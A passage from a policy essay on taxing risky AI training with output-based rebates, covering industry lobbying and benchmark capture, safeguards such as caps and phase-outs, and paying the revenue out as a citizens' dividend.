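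Officials can't check companies' claims about relocation, and large companies can make theirs more convincing. Unlike a start-up with one supplier, a large company that already rents data centres in several countries can point to the site where its next training run might go. Yet the multinationals in the European studies also had sites abroad and did not shift their emissions there.

Developers could also ask for benchmarks that fit their own methods. Suppose the leader has an intensity of 0.6 and the benchmark is 0.4. The leader argues that its long-running agents differ from ordinary chatbots and need a separate benchmark. If it is the only large seller of such agents, the new benchmark will be close to 0.6. Its rebate then rises from $1.60 to $2.40 per unit, which adds $400 million a year on 500 million units. A competitor that does the same work with a safer kind of system still gets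 $1.60. The request is hard to refuse because it might be reasonable, since officials do need to compare similar systems.

Faivre and Cen expect this kind of pressure on any AI tax because the companies are rich and technically expert, while the people who would benefit from the tax are numerous and unorganised. They warn that developers could obtain narrow tax bases, exemptions, credits or convenient reporting measures, leaving a weak tax that protects established firms and shifts costs to smaller ones. They also cite evidence that companies which lobby more pay lower effective tax rates, but this is only a correlation, and large multinationals have both more lobbyists and more ways to reduce their tax.

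The leading AI developers have built up the capacity to lobby. The table combines federal disclosures reported in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. OpenAI's 2025 figures cover only its for-profit company.

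| Federal lobbying | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $910,000 | $620,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter. In early 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can spend even more on elections. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times report that Meta set aside $65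 million to help elect state officials friendly to AI.

Spending on AI lobbying is small compared with what a rebate would be worth. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from all AI-related work in 2025, less than a sixth of developer A's yearly rebate of $800 million.

The figures are weak evidence of what the companies would ask for. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. But a company can sincerely want stricter safety rules and still want a generous benchmark.

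Once a rebate exists, its recipients can find new reasons to keep it. The think tank Bruegel observes that European industry defends free allowances as a source of capital as well as protection against leakage. The argument about capital would still apply even if every other country adopted the same carbon price.

### Whether favouring the leaders could be safer

Some people might accept a scheme that favours the leading developers. If the leaders are more careful than the companies behind them, or if a larger lead discourages rivals from racing, strengthening them could make a catastrophe less likely. Gan's racing model gives this argument some support, since each laboratory in it races harder when it has more competitors. In Jensen and colleagues' race model, however, helping the more careful developer reduces the danger only under fairly narrow conditions.

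An output-based rebate is also a poor way to reward care because it is paid on sales, so a careless leader receives as much per unit as a careful one. If the refund is based on market share, a careful developer that won 80% of the market would get back 80% of any extra tax it paid, and would keep only a fifth of the tax's incentive to stay careful.

The rebate might still help if it drew customers away from open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The effect would probably be modest, because customers of closed models already pay more than five times as much per token, so most of them evidently choose those models for reasons other than price. Yet some customers seem to respond to price. As open models' average price fell to about a third of its earlier level, their share of American businesses' token use rose from 11% to 19%, though better open models could also explain the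 rise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, rejects the goal of a protected lead. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible for the world, because a few executives or a president could end up controlling vast numbers of highly capable systems. He would let other companies and countries catch up, while slowing everyone down and making research public. He also argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American developers slows Chinese ones too. If he is right, a rebate that funds faster American progress to keep China behind would speed up Chinese developers as well.

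### What safeguards would prevent

**A fixed benchmark** restores the full reward of τ per point regardless of a developer's market share. Developers could still inflate output, and they would have a reason to lobby over the benchmark's level. If a government wanted the benchmark to follow the industry, it could instead cap each developer's weight in the average at, say, 10% and use a fixed figure for the remaining weight. Every developer would then keep at least 90% of the incentive, but revenue and rebates would no longer balance exactly.

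Capping the rebate per company limits both windfalls and useless output, but it also removes the protection against leakage where sales are largest. If the cap is $500 million, developer A reaches it after 312.5 million units. It earns no rebate on further units, so it has to charge $8.00 for each to cover its costs and may lose the sale to the foreign rival, which charges $7.00. A cap would also need strict rules on affiliates, or A would split into two companies.

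In principle, a scheduled decline makes it harder for a rebate to outlast its purpose. Suppose the $1.60 rebate falls by 16 cents a year. After four cuts, A receives $480 million a year and pays a net $520 million, slightly more than the $500 million yearly cost of moving. If nothing else has changed, A now has a reason to leave and a convincing case for stopping the cuts. A schedule therefore works only if other countries adopt similar taxes in the meantime or moving becomes more expensive. The EU's attempt to delay its phase-out shows that a schedule gives little protection against a later legislature. Requiring a vote to continue the rebate, instead of a vote to end it, would at least put the burden of winning that vote on those who want to keep it.

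Start-ups need **an advance credit** because they pay the training tax before they can earn rebates. The government could lend the start-up in the earlier example $80 million towards its $100 million tax and cancel the debt once it had served 50 trillion tokens. The credit should be a fixed sum, because covering 80% of whatever the start-up owed would work like an 80% discount and remove most of the reward for safer training. If three in four start-ups failed and couldn't repay, the government would lose an average of $60 million per borrower, and the failed start-ups would have paid only a fifth of the tax on the risky models they trained. The credit might also draw more laboratories into the race. A government worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably decide not to offer it.

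Independent officials could set the benchmark under a rule written into law, with no power to grant special categories at a company's request. They would mainly lack knowledge, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. Keeping 1% of the revenue for administration, about the most Sweden keeps, would yield $10 million a year from A's tax alone, more than Anthropic spends on federal lobbying at its mid-2026 rate. That would pay for some expertise, but it wouldn't match what the companies can pay their own researchers.

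Public accounts would show each developer's output, risk score, tax and rebate. De Bruyn and colleagues could calculate windfalls for each company because the EU publishes allocations and emissions for each plant. But their study appeared 16 years after the market opened, and companies still receive free allowances. Competitors would have the knowledge and motive to expose inflated output and invented categories, so publication is most useful against those. It is least useful against a generous benchmark, because all developers benefit from it.

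### Paying the revenue to citizens

A government could avoid most of these problems by paying the money to the public. The best-known recent proposal for this is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and limit the growth of computing power and robots. Governments auction permits for that limited capacity and use the proceeds for a citizens' dividend, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as sending most of the permit fees to all American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032.

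Such a dividend affects developers in the same way as a lump-sum rebate paid to somebody else. No company can increase it by selling more, so market share doesn't weaken developers' incentive to cut risk, and generating useless tokens earns them nothing. Start-ups and established developers face the same charge. Developers would have no rebate benchmark to lobby over, but they would still lobby over the tax rate and how officials score their models.

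Like any lump-sum rebate, the dividend does nothing to keep activity at home. Plan A deals with this through its international agreement, which is meant to cover every country with a major AI programme. *The AI Dividend*, a proposal for an American fee on AI-generated output, deals with it by charging foreign services too. A country with neither an agreement nor a way to tax foreign competitors would have to choose between letting leading developers capture the rebate and letting activity move abroad.

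A risk tax would also pay a much smaller dividend than Plan A's $45,000, which depends on permits being extremely valuable in an economy that AI has already transformed. If five developers each owe $1 billion and two leave, the remaining $3 billion comes to about $11 for each American adult. Unlike an $11 payment, a $45,000 payment would give voters a strong reason to defend the charge against lobbying, but also a reason to want more permits sold.

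A dividend wouldn't end the political conflict either. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, predicts that leading AI companies will be unhappy about losing market share under the plan, particularly because of its rules on publishing research. When Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026, political committees funded by the technology industry were already spending heavily to defeat him, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Because the spending began before the proposal, it isn't evidence that they opposed the dividend itself.

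A government could also split the tax revenue between developers and the public. In the earlier example, leakage justified a rebate of only $0.72 per unit. A would get back $360 million on its 500 million units, and the public would keep the other $640 million of A's $1 billion tax. A would have $440 million a year less to gain from the scheme. But its net tax of $640 million would exceed the $500 million a year it would cost to move, so A would leave unless the government accepted a larger rebate or made leaving more expensive.
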